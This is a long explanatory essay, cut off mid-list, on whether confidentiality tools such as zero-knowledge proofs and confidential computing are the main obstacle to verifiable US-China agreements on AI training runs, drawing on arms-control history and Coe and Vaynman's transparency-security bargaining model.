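# Is privacy-preserving technology the binding constraint on international AI agreements?

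## What would an AI agreement have to check, and what would each side keep secret?

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping to it. States that promised to limit or report their most powerful AI systems would have to do much of this checking inside each other's data centres, where companies use specialised chips to train large models and run them for users. These data centres also hold trade secrets, customers' private data and some military work. Since about 2020, researchers have been designing checks that would expose as little of this as possible. They place much of their hope in confidentiality tools, or privacy-preserving technology, which let one party check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. Some researchers think better tools would make agreements feasible, while others think governments would decline to sign even if the tools were perfect.

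### Declaring a training run

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and to forbid any such run that is undeclared or unmonitored. Daley (2026) works through this case in *Proving the Negative* and describes it as a bargain for warning, in which both countries keep building AI but each gives up some of its power to surprise the other. A jointly run technical secretariat would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. Nothing like it exists yet, though the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (Fortune, 2026, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

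Why count computation at all? The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons, mostly physical ones. Data and algorithms copy easily, whereas large training runs need big clusters of chips, and a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The amount of computation in a run is also easy to write down:

computation = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

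If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, for example, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that, would cross it in about 29 days. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

An inspector would start with the chip count, which puts an upper limit on what a site could have done. But a rival could also learn from it how much computing the state could mobilise in a crisis, and where. Researchers disagree about how sensitive this information is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider declarations of ownership much less sensitive than declarations of use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack,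 Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more concerned about location, because a military that regards its chips as a crucial part of its power will not want a rival to know where all of them are.

The number of chips sets only an upper limit on how much computing was done. The same 100,000 chips could have stood idle for the month or run at full capacity, so the inspector also wants a record of use over time, from power meters, network traffic or the operator's logs. It is harder to limit what that record leaks. Daley notes that a series of harmless-looking totals can reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that outages show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures, hiring and publications, those totals start to give away development schedules. The inspected state also has to worry about what better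 software will extract from the stored records in five years.

Even a perfect usage log would not show what the chips were doing. The same cluster can train a new model or serve an old one to customers, and Harack and colleagues warn that hardware data alone is often not enough to tell types of work apart. An operator could also split one large run into a thousand small jobs. An inspector therefore needs to know something about the code and whether two jobs contributed to the same model. Finding this out would involve the information a laboratory guards most closely. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a full declaration of use would include the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training code, and both training and usage data.

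Some of the worry about secrecy may be overdone for industry-level technical figures. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the leading companies in both countries probably know these figures already, so publishing them would change little. That argument does not apply to code or model weights.

How much of this the inspector needs depends on how the claim is worded. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, treats turning a governance goal into a concrete, checkable claim as a separate task. For example, the goal of "no surprises" could become the fairly narrow claim that "this run used at most so many operations, on these chips, between these dates."

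### What each side would keep back

The first secret to protect is the model weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Both the companies that paid for the training and the US government fear this loss. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, said that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing as the best models began to offer a tactical advantage in cyber operations. Lohn's example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that outsiders could not then try, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. On the Chinese side, Chatham House, the London policy institute, states that China cannot accept provisions that give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes.

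Training data and methods are a different kind of secret from model weights. Guards can watch for weights leaving the building because the file is enormous, but a training method may be simple enough for a competent inspector to remember. Companies fear losing their methods to domestic competitors as much as to foreign ones, while governments fear that a leak would help a rival state catch up.

Customer data also has to stay secret. It includes the questions people type, the documents they upload, and the records that a hospital or bank processes on rented chips. Exposure would hurt the customers most directly, and the cloud company that hosts them would lose their business if they stopped believing its promises. This data is almost irrelevant to whether a training run crossed a threshold, but inspectors would see it if they looked at raw traffic.

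Military and intelligence work is the hardest category. The fact that a site does such work can be secret, as can its capacity and purpose. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies fear giving an adversary targets or revealing what they can and cannot do. Harack and colleagues plan for a treaty that covers even these agencies' sensitive uses of AI. They expect verification there to be dramatically harder than in civilian settings, because few methods can check compliance without revealing something unrelated to the agreement.

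The inspecting side also has secrets to keep. For example, a test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons itself contains dangerous knowledge (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*). A developer who sees the questions beforehand can also train the model to pass them. Keeping tests secret would matter a great deal for an agreement that set safety tests, but it hardly matters in the declaration case, because counting operations doesn't require a test.

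### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job in two. The first part is to check that all declared computing, which a state has reported, obeys the rule. The second is to check that there is no large amount of undeclared computing, which the state has hidden or left out of its reports. If both conditions hold, all large-scale computing obeys the rule. The two checks need quite different evidence.

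An inspector checking declared computing has to catch false reports, such as a laboratory reporting a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations as a third of that size. The inspector also has to catch accurate reports of forbidden work, which a laboratory might file in the hope that nobody will read them closely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates methods that monitor chips while they work from audits that expose false declarations afterwards. If the purpose of an agreement is to give warning, an audit is of limited use after the laboratory has trained and copied the model.

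A cheat could hide undeclared computing in spare hours on a cluster the inspector knows about, or in a cluster nobody has reported. A careful cheat might split it between the two so that neither amount looks large. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, for instance checking each amount against half the threshold that matters.

Proving that something does not exist is harder than proving that it does, but chips are physical objects, which helps a bit. Harack and colleagues observe that when the supply of an input is known and finite, each unit a state accounts for leaves fewer that could be used in secret. The remainder may still be enough to matter. If a country had a million chips of the kind described above and inspectors had accounted for 95 per cent of them, the other 50,000 could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. This estimate also depends on the count of a million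 being right, and a factory making chips in secret would make that count too low.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks secret data centres as the hardest challenge. It predicts that the problem will get worse once AI systems can do AI research without many human experts, because a hidden project would then need little besides chips. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how an international system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although in each case the weapons programme came to light, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon.

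Much of the search for hidden sites relies on unilateral monitoring, which uses satellites, intelligence and other means that don't require the suspected state's help. Wasil and colleagues list heat signatures, power consumption, customs records and large payments among the clues. Confidentiality tools are mostly useful for checking declared sites, where a state opens its records and wants to limit what the other side learns from them.

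### The basic tools

Three tools recur in the proposals, though Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the parts.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a laboratory could use one to prove that a run stayed under the threshold while keeping its code, data and weights secret.

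Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a chip, called an enclave, which hides the data. Both sides read the program beforehand, each supplies its data in encrypted form, and a digital signature confirms that the answer came from that program. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that current versions would withstand attackers from every state.

A trusted cluster is a small set of computers that both sides have inspected and secured. It examines sensitive records and releases only the verdict. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspecting state supplies the machines and protects them from tampering, while the inspected state controls what information leaves. The records could come from a network tap, a device that records the data passing between AI chips to check what the operator declared. The cluster could test these records by recomputation, re-running a sample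 of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.

### What would make an obstacle binding

An obstacle is the binding constraint on an international AI agreement if removing it, while the other obstacles stay in place, would lead to an agreement.

In a thought experiment about confidentiality, the US and Chinese governments receive a device that can check any claim about any declared computation without leaking anything. Everything else stays the same, including how much each government wants a deal, what its military will tolerate, and how well it can find a hidden data centre. A government that had refused a deal only because it feared what inspection would expose would now sign, but one that had refused because it expected to win the race would have no new reason to stop racing. The experiment can also be reversed, with two governments that are eager for a deal but have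 only today's tools.

Whether privacy-preserving technology is the binding constraint depends on how the obstacles to an agreement combine. Baker and colleagues describe detection as a weakest-link problem. A cheat picks the part of the inspection system least likely to catch a violation, so the system is about as good as its worst part. Obstacles to signing an agreement may work the same way. If a defence ministry has a veto and intends to use it, even perfect cryptography won't make a difference until the veto is removed. Two obstacles can also each be enough to block an agreement, in which case removing only one achieves nothing and no single obstacle is the binding constraint.

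Alternatively, each obstacle may lower the odds of an agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement needs adequate confidentiality (a 50 per cent chance), enough political interest (20 per cent) and military consent (50 per cent), and that these are independent. The chance of getting all three is 5 per cent. Perfect confidentiality tools would raise it to 10 per cent, and certain political interest would raise it to 25 per cent. No obstacle is the binding constraint in a strict sense, because removing any of them helps. A funder would also want to know what each improvement costs. Much of the disagreement about confidentiality tools could be between people who see the obstacles as a chain, in which only the weakest link matters, and people who think each obstacle lowers the odds.

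One view is that confidentiality is the obstacle to an agreement. Harack argues that competition makes states and companies unwilling to reveal what they are doing. Harack sees cryptography as a way round this because the parties can write code that retains only the result of a check, which no human inspector can promise to do. Two governments may both prefer a deal to an unrestrained race but not sign it because each fears that the other will cheat, or that the checks against cheating will expose its secrets. Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data centres verifiable, and that investing in verification now would widen the political choices later. Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot system, argues similarly in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that the right technology could let the US and China slow down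 together without naively trusting each other.

The rival view is that the obstacles are political. Chatham House argues that the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home if it wished. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, draws on the naval arms race after the First World War, which stopped only in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford it and the Americans had little need for more ships. Koonin, in a Hoover Institution paper, lists national self-interest as a problem separate from verification, so solving verification would not remove it. Proponents of this view also point to clauses or practices that exempt defence and national-security uses from an agreement, and to mistrust so deep that any remaining gap in the checks becomes a reason to refuse. Daley devotes most of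 the essay to the technical difficulty but assumes a shared interest in warning at the outset, reasoning that verification cannot create one.

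## Why might fear of exposing secrets prevent an agreement that both sides want?

Harack argues that, with the right tools, the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. A Chinese laboratory would run an agreed program on its private records, and the United States would receive only the answer and proof that the agreed program had run on the right records.

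The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated a system in which several organisations jointly inspect code, then run it on data they keep private from one another. Nvidia's recent AI chips support confidential computing, which Harack thinks is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. For state secrets, Harack suggests chips that issue cryptographic commitments, which are short fingerprints that identify the data a computation used without revealing it. A trusted cluster would later check that the original data matches the fingerprints and follows the rules.

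The most developed case that fear of exposure prevents agreements comes from the study of weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman ask why states spend so much on arms, about 2.2 per cent of world output in 2016, when a treaty could give them the same balance of power for less money. They argue that states rarely let inspectors in because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal information useful to a rival. In their view, the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could allow inspections.

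### A bargain between two states

The model has two players, a monitor and a monitored state, who in every period divide a prize worth 1 that represents whatever they are disputing. The monitor either offers a division or starts a conflict, which can mean war, sanctions or building up its own weapons. The monitored state chooses whether to let inspectors in and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can then try to arm. Trying reduces its payoff by k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt succeeds, everybody can see the new weapons. If it fails, the monitor notices the attempt with probability τ.

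Letting inspectors in increases transparency, but it can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict at the monitored state's expense, because inspectors may identify targets or weak points.

Without a deal, the monitored state arms itself, and the monitor either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Either way, they waste something they could have shared. The monitored state also keeps inspectors out. In the paper's online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that it does so to protect what inspectors might see besides the weapons programme, which is no secret in the model.

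Under a deal, the monitored state promises not to arm, and the monitor pays for the promise with better offers. Proposition 3 of the paper gives two conditions for a deal that involves inspectors. The first expresses what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − F) − k

The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − δ). W is the monitored state's expected payoff from a conflict once it has armed, and F is its payoff if the monitor catches it cheating. S is the surplus, which is what remains of the total after both sides receive what they would get if the deal broke down. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the potential gain from cheating minus the cost of arming.

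The second condition expresses the security requirement:

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what the monitor would get by starting a conflict while its inspectors still had access, using what they had learned. N is what the monitored state would get with no deal, when it could expel the inspectors and start arming. The left side adds what each player could get from its best alternative to the deal. If the sum is more than everything there is to share, no division will keep both players in the deal. M rises as inspections become more thorough, so inspections must detect enough to meet the transparency requirement but not so much that they violate the security requirement.

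Under Corollary 1, a deal without inspectors is possible only if unilateral monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. Where it isn't, a deal exists under Corollary 3 only if the minimum level of detection is no higher than the maximum. Corollary 2 is the most relevant to confidentiality. If inspections reveal nothing that would help in a conflict, the two sides will always make a deal, and the inspections never have to be perfect.

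In Coe and Vaynman's model, perfect monitoring that exposes no secrets always makes an agreement possible, a result they call counterintuitive. It holds even if the monitored state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and the monitor would be slow to respond. The monitor would learn of any cheating at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a treaty. Signing therefore does not weaken it militarily, and both sides save the cost of the race. If the model's other assumptions hold for two governments, the thought experiment's leak-proof device would be enough to produce an agreement between them, and confidentiality would be the binding constraint.

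The model also assumes that each government acts as a single person and knows the other's payoffs. The outcome without a deal remains possible in every case, so Corollary 2 strictly proves only that a deal is available. Coe and Vaynman assume that states will choose a better option when they have one. Verification researchers sometimes start from a similar premise. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes committed support from key decision-makers.

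The agreement also depends heavily on compensation, because the monitor makes concessions on whatever the two are disputing in return for restraint. Daley describes an agreement to declare training runs that includes no such concessions, and acknowledges that a government expecting a lasting lead from AI would have little reason to join. Corollary 2 implies that such a government would join if the concessions were large enough, but it is hard to think what China could offer the United States, or the reverse, that would be worth as much as a lasting lead.

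The United States and China would each monitor the other. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case and get similar results, except that there is no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either side.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from Coe and Vaynman. The discount factor is 0.9, so the players have a total of 10 to share. An attempt to arm lowers the monitored state's payoff by 0.1 and has a 0.2 chance of success in each period. Unilateral monitoring detects a failed attempt one time in ten. In a conflict, the monitor would get 4.6 and the monitored state would get 4. If the monitored state had armed first, it would get 8.5 instead. Without a deal, the two players end up in conflict, which destroys 1.4 of the 10.

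A deal without inspectors fails because a cheat's expected gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8.5 − 4) − 0.1 = 0.71, and the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) × 1.4, or about 0.35.

Suppose inspections leak secrets, and let g be the amount of conflict value that moves from the monitored state to the monitor for each unit of added detection. If g = 1 and inspectors raise detection from 0.1 to 0.6, the monitor's conflict value rises from 4.6 to 5.1 and the monitored state's falls from 4 to 3.5. The deal holds because a cheater now expects to lose 0.86 and gain 0.80, and the two ways out add up to 9.9, just under the 10 available. If g = 2, the same inspections fail because the gain from cheating rises to 0.89, which exceeds the expected loss, and the ways out add up to 10.35, more than the 10 available.

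| Leakage (g) | Lowest detection that deters cheating | Highest detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | no limit | yes |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.71 | yes |
| 1.32 | 0.56 | 0.56 | only just |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.41 | no |

A confidentiality tool would work by lowering g, and it would not have to be perfect. In this example, cutting leakage by about a third, from 2 to 1.3, makes a deal possible. However, the two governments would have to settle on a level of inspection in the narrow range between about 0.56 and 0.57.

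No deal exists if arming is profitable enough in itself, even when inspections catch every violation and leak nothing. With k at −1, each attempt to arm brings in 1 instead of losing 0.1, and a side that cheats expects to gain 1.81 and lose 1.26. Under the same inspections, a deal becomes impossible once the profit exceeds 0.45 per attempt.

Perfect monitoring can also fail when arming is fast. With the cost back at 0.1, it fails if the chance of successfully arming in each period is above about 0.34, because the state will too often have armed before the monitor can respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude both cases by assuming that arming has a cost and that periods are short enough for little arming to happen in each.

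### Is building AI a cost?

Treating the building of missiles as a cost made sense because missiles earn nothing, but AI models earn money. Coe and Vaynman mention a comparable problem in a footnote. The great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have made limits on armies easier to check from outside by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That ban would have lost them the economic value of cars and lorries, a kind of loss that Coe and Vaynman's model does not include. A treaty that capped all large training runs would resemble the vehicle ban, since each government would be giving up a valuable industry along with a possible weapon.

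How well the model fits depends on what the agreement forbids. If states only have to declare large runs, a laboratory may still train and sell whatever it likes, and only secret runs are forbidden. A secret run ties up chips that could have served paying customers, and its product is hard to sell without somebody asking where it came from. In this case k is probably above zero and the model fits fairly well, though it fits a cap much less well.

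Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that however useful superintelligence might be, states racing to build it would risk war with a rival trying to stop them, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those figures, a government does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine, so fairly rough verification would be enough.

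The figures are illustrative, and the argument holds only if governments see the race this way. Katzke and Futerman themselves think political will is a bigger barrier than technical means. Their argument is also in tension with Corollary 2. They expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if AI capabilities improve extremely fast. That corresponds to a high λ in the model, and even perfect monitoring fails if λ is high enough.

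### Warships, missiles and Saddam's palaces

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The interwar comparison is the clearest, because it involves the same governments in the same years.

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so checking would have required inspectors. The governments knew that inspections could work, since Allied officers had supervised German disarmament after 1919. But the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level".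 If inspectors revealed this, France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The Americans worried about what Japan would learn about American defences in the Philippines.

Leicht's account of the naval race explains why governments wanted to stop, and Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why they could agree on battleships but not on aircraft. In the British case, a confidentiality tool that reported only whether stocks were below a ceiling would have hidden how far below it they were. It would not have settled how quickly an airline could be converted into an air force.

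In 1964, the United States proposed that both Cold War superpowers freeze their long-range missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspectors to check. Moscow refused the inspectors. American officials privately did not want them either, because the inspectors might learn about US warheads. In 1972 the two governments signed a similar strategic arms agreement, SALT I, which needed no inspectors because satellites had improved. Satellites could photograph launchers but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers.

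In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) give more weight to a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and military missiles, so seeing a site did not reveal its purpose. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. On either account, the superpowers avoided the secrecy problem by doing without access. That is evidence that inspections were a real obstacle, but it does not show whether safer inspections would have removed it. Politics had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, but by the 1970s it had caught up.

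Inspections did become acceptable in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, which produced the INF Treaty of 1987. The missiles were on launchers that could move at night, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded access to any missile-related site at any time. Soviet officials believed the Americans would use this access to study Soviet weapons. As a treaty came closer, American officials began to imagine Soviet inspectors in American stealth and radar plants. They nicknamed the demand "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into even a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections.

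A technical problem could have prevented the treaty. The Soviet Union built the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same plant as the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages. Inspectors who opened every canister would have learned far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would accept. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that checked the dimensions of the second stage through the closed canister, so it was in effect a confidentiality tool. The Soviets took its limits seriously and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

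Coe and Vaynman think the scanner helped to convince Soviet negotiators that the risks were low, but it is unlikely to explain the whole change in Moscow. When the Politburo debated inspections of forces in Europe in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders outvoted him. Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had been basically an effort to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside the missile factories, which was further than the Americans wanted to go. Coe and Vaynman rightly count this as a fall in the perceived severity of the trade-off, but it happened largely because Soviet leaders cared less about exposing the same secrets.

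The theory that fear of exposing secrets prevents agreements is hard to test because it depends on how dangerous governments believe exposure to be, and a government that wants a deal has a reason to see less danger. A government that doesn't want one can demand inspections it expects the other side to refuse. The United States sometimes did this during the Cold War to take the moral high ground, offering inspections it would not have considered safe for itself. Some historians, including Nancy Gallagher, see domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspections had exposed no secrets, governments could have agreed to all the monitoring their hawks asked for.

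Other evidence suggests that the fear of exposure was often sincere. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where they put no military secrets at risk, but rejected them at home. In 1984 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies all privately opposed a US proposal to open government sites to inspectors under a chemical weapons treaty, because it would have given the Soviet Union access to secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

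The case with the highest stakes is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Washington mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his own life. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Inspectors had to see his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In recordings the Americans later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

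Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. That may be too strong. Inspections that leaked nothing would have removed Saddam's main reason to refuse them, but the Americans would also have had to prefer leaving a disarmed Saddam in power to removing him. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to be permanent.

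The case does help Harack's argument in one way. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could ease the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but American intelligence reportedly infiltrated their organisation. Harack hopes that code which both sides have read would be harder to subvert than a human organisation.

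### Why some technologies are harder than others

Coe and Vaynman leave the severity of the trade-off to be judged case by case, while Vaynman and Volpe try to predict it from the technology. They graded 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons, on two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easy it is to tell military uses from civilian ones. When this is low, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When this is high, a close look reveals more about everything else. In the worked example, low distinguishability would raise the level of detection that a deal needs, and high integration would raise g.

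| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows that a deal is possible even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. States still accepted inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and Vaynman and Volpe think this was because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would send inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about military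 secrets outside the nuclear programme.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table the dead zone. Satellites entered it during the 1970s. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell what they were for. Later, a spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it, and both the armed forces and commercial firms had come to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspectors could in principle distinguish weapons from peaceful satellites, but that inspections might reveal enough to create "an unacceptable risk". The last of these failures overlapped with the INF Treaty, under which the American and Soviet governments accepted inspectors in missile plants while still refusing to let them near satellites. Because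 much of the politics was the same in both cases, the comparison supports the confidentiality view better than any single case does.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Inspectors could tell whether a system was military only by examining its inner workings, and armed forces and companies will use AI for so many things that even limited access could expose other secrets. They consider the obstacles to controlling military AI insurmountable, and advise governments to set rules for behaviour instead of limiting what each side may own. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

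Katzke and Futerman apply the same two properties to superintelligence and reach the opposite conclusion. They think a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and so would stand out, and that nothing else would depend on a system that did not yet exist. States could further reduce the risk of exposing secrets by keeping these training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. They admit that their conclusion would change if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites or to use far fewer chips.

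Their argument works best for a separate, purpose-built project. Daley describes a more common case, where one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector there would be exposed to the secrets of all of them at once, much as Vaynman and Volpe expect.

Yet the forecast takes the methods of inspection as given and assumes that a close look at an AI system must disclose what is inside it. Suppose a tool allowed close inspection without revealing everything else. Different uses of AI would be as hard to tell apart as before, but AI would then sit next to nuclear technology in the table, where inspection is intrusive and difficult but states have agreed to it. This is probably the strongest argument for putting confidentiality tools first.

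Such a tool would have to keep up with progress in analysis. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that technology which improves monitoring can also improve espionage, and asks whether a new method gives states demonstrable control over the information it collects. Daley turns this into a design rule, filterability, which requires that the inspected state can verify what the inspectors' channels collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it conjecture that anyone can achieve this against a hostile state. An inspected government that expects analysis software to keep improving will offer less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to ask for more access. In the worked example, if better analysis of the same records raised leakage from 1 to just 1.4, the deal would become impossible.

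## How well can today's tools check a data centre without exposing its secrets?

Engineers are developing five tools that might reduce how much secret information a data centre inspection leaks without weakening detection. The declared training run from earlier, 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips over 29 days, is a fair test for all of them. In that example, the inspector wants to know whether the laboratory's report is true and whether the chips did anything else.

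### Zero-knowledge proofs

A proof begins with a commitment, the same kind of fingerprint that Harack wants chips to issue. The laboratory provides one for its weights and training data, and any later change to the data would produce a different fingerprint. The laboratory then rewrites the computation as a long list of whole-number equations, called constraints. Multiplying two matrices, for example, becomes many multiplications and additions. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the laboratory uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

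It must then show that it knows values satisfying all the equations, without disclosing them. Most provers that can handle large language models rely on the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum too long for the inspector to add up. Suppose the laboratory claims that

Σ g(x₁, …, xₙ) = v

where each x is 0 or 1, so the sum has 2ⁿ terms. The laboratory leaves x₁ open, adds up over all the other variables, and sends the result, a polynomial p of low degree. The inspector checks that p(0) + p(1) = v, picks a random number r, and asks for a proof that the remaining sum equals p(r). Each round removes one variable, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. If the total is false, the laboratory has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the random r almost certainly carries the error into the next round, and the last check, against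 the commitment, exposes it. Random masking keeps the messages from giving anything away.

Checking a proof takes the inspector milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes the laboratory far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported proving times. For running a finished model, proving takes between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token (a word or part of a word). For fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, proving one step takes two to four minutes on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran the same software on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step.

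Part of the trouble is that manufacturers build AI chips for short, rounded numbers, while many of these proofs need exact numbers about 256 bits long. A proof also has to cover every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the software has to set aside about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total.

If proving every step of the declared run takes 1,000 times as much computation as the run itself, it would keep the same 100,000 chips busy for about 80 years, or nearly 900 years if it takes 11,000 times as much. Both estimates assume that a ratio measured when fine-tuning small models also applies to training a large one from scratch.

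Proof times are falling quickly, at least for running models. In 2025, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues) cited an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. The newest system in Xia and colleagues' survey, from the company Attestable, proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip, so it would prove an answer of the same length in about 38 seconds. The hardware and security settings differ, so the exact speed-up is uncertain, but it is clearly very large.

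A laboratory could also commit to its work as it goes and prove only the steps that the inspector later picks at random. Xia and colleagues describe a similar system for fine-tuning that re-runs the chosen parts in trusted hardware instead of proving them. Training took 11 to 36 per cent longer with this system. The laboratory also has to keep the records, which for a 14-billion-parameter model came to roughly 180 to 300 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

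*zkLLMPoT* (2026), by Liang, Guo and colleagues, proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. Proving takes the same amount of work however long the training took, and only about two minutes for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model. However, the proof can't verify the declared run, because it doesn't count the operations that went into the model. Proofs about running a model have a similar gap. Xia and colleagues warn that a valid proof does not show that a large model ran, since somebody could choose weights that make most of the computation trivial.

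Proofs of training hide the weights and the data but reveal the training procedure, because the public rule for checking the proof contains it, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) found a way to prove that a secret program meets a public specification. Their prototype can handle systems with about two million possible states in two hours, which is enough for a simple network protocol but far too few for a laboratory's training code. They also warn that a detailed enough specification could itself reveal the secret.

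### Confidential computing

An enclave is much cheaper, since the chip runs the program in the ordinary way and signs a report about it. The signing process, called attestation, goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into the chip and publishes a certificate for it.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of its own basic software and of the program it has loaded.
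3. The inspector sends a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together.
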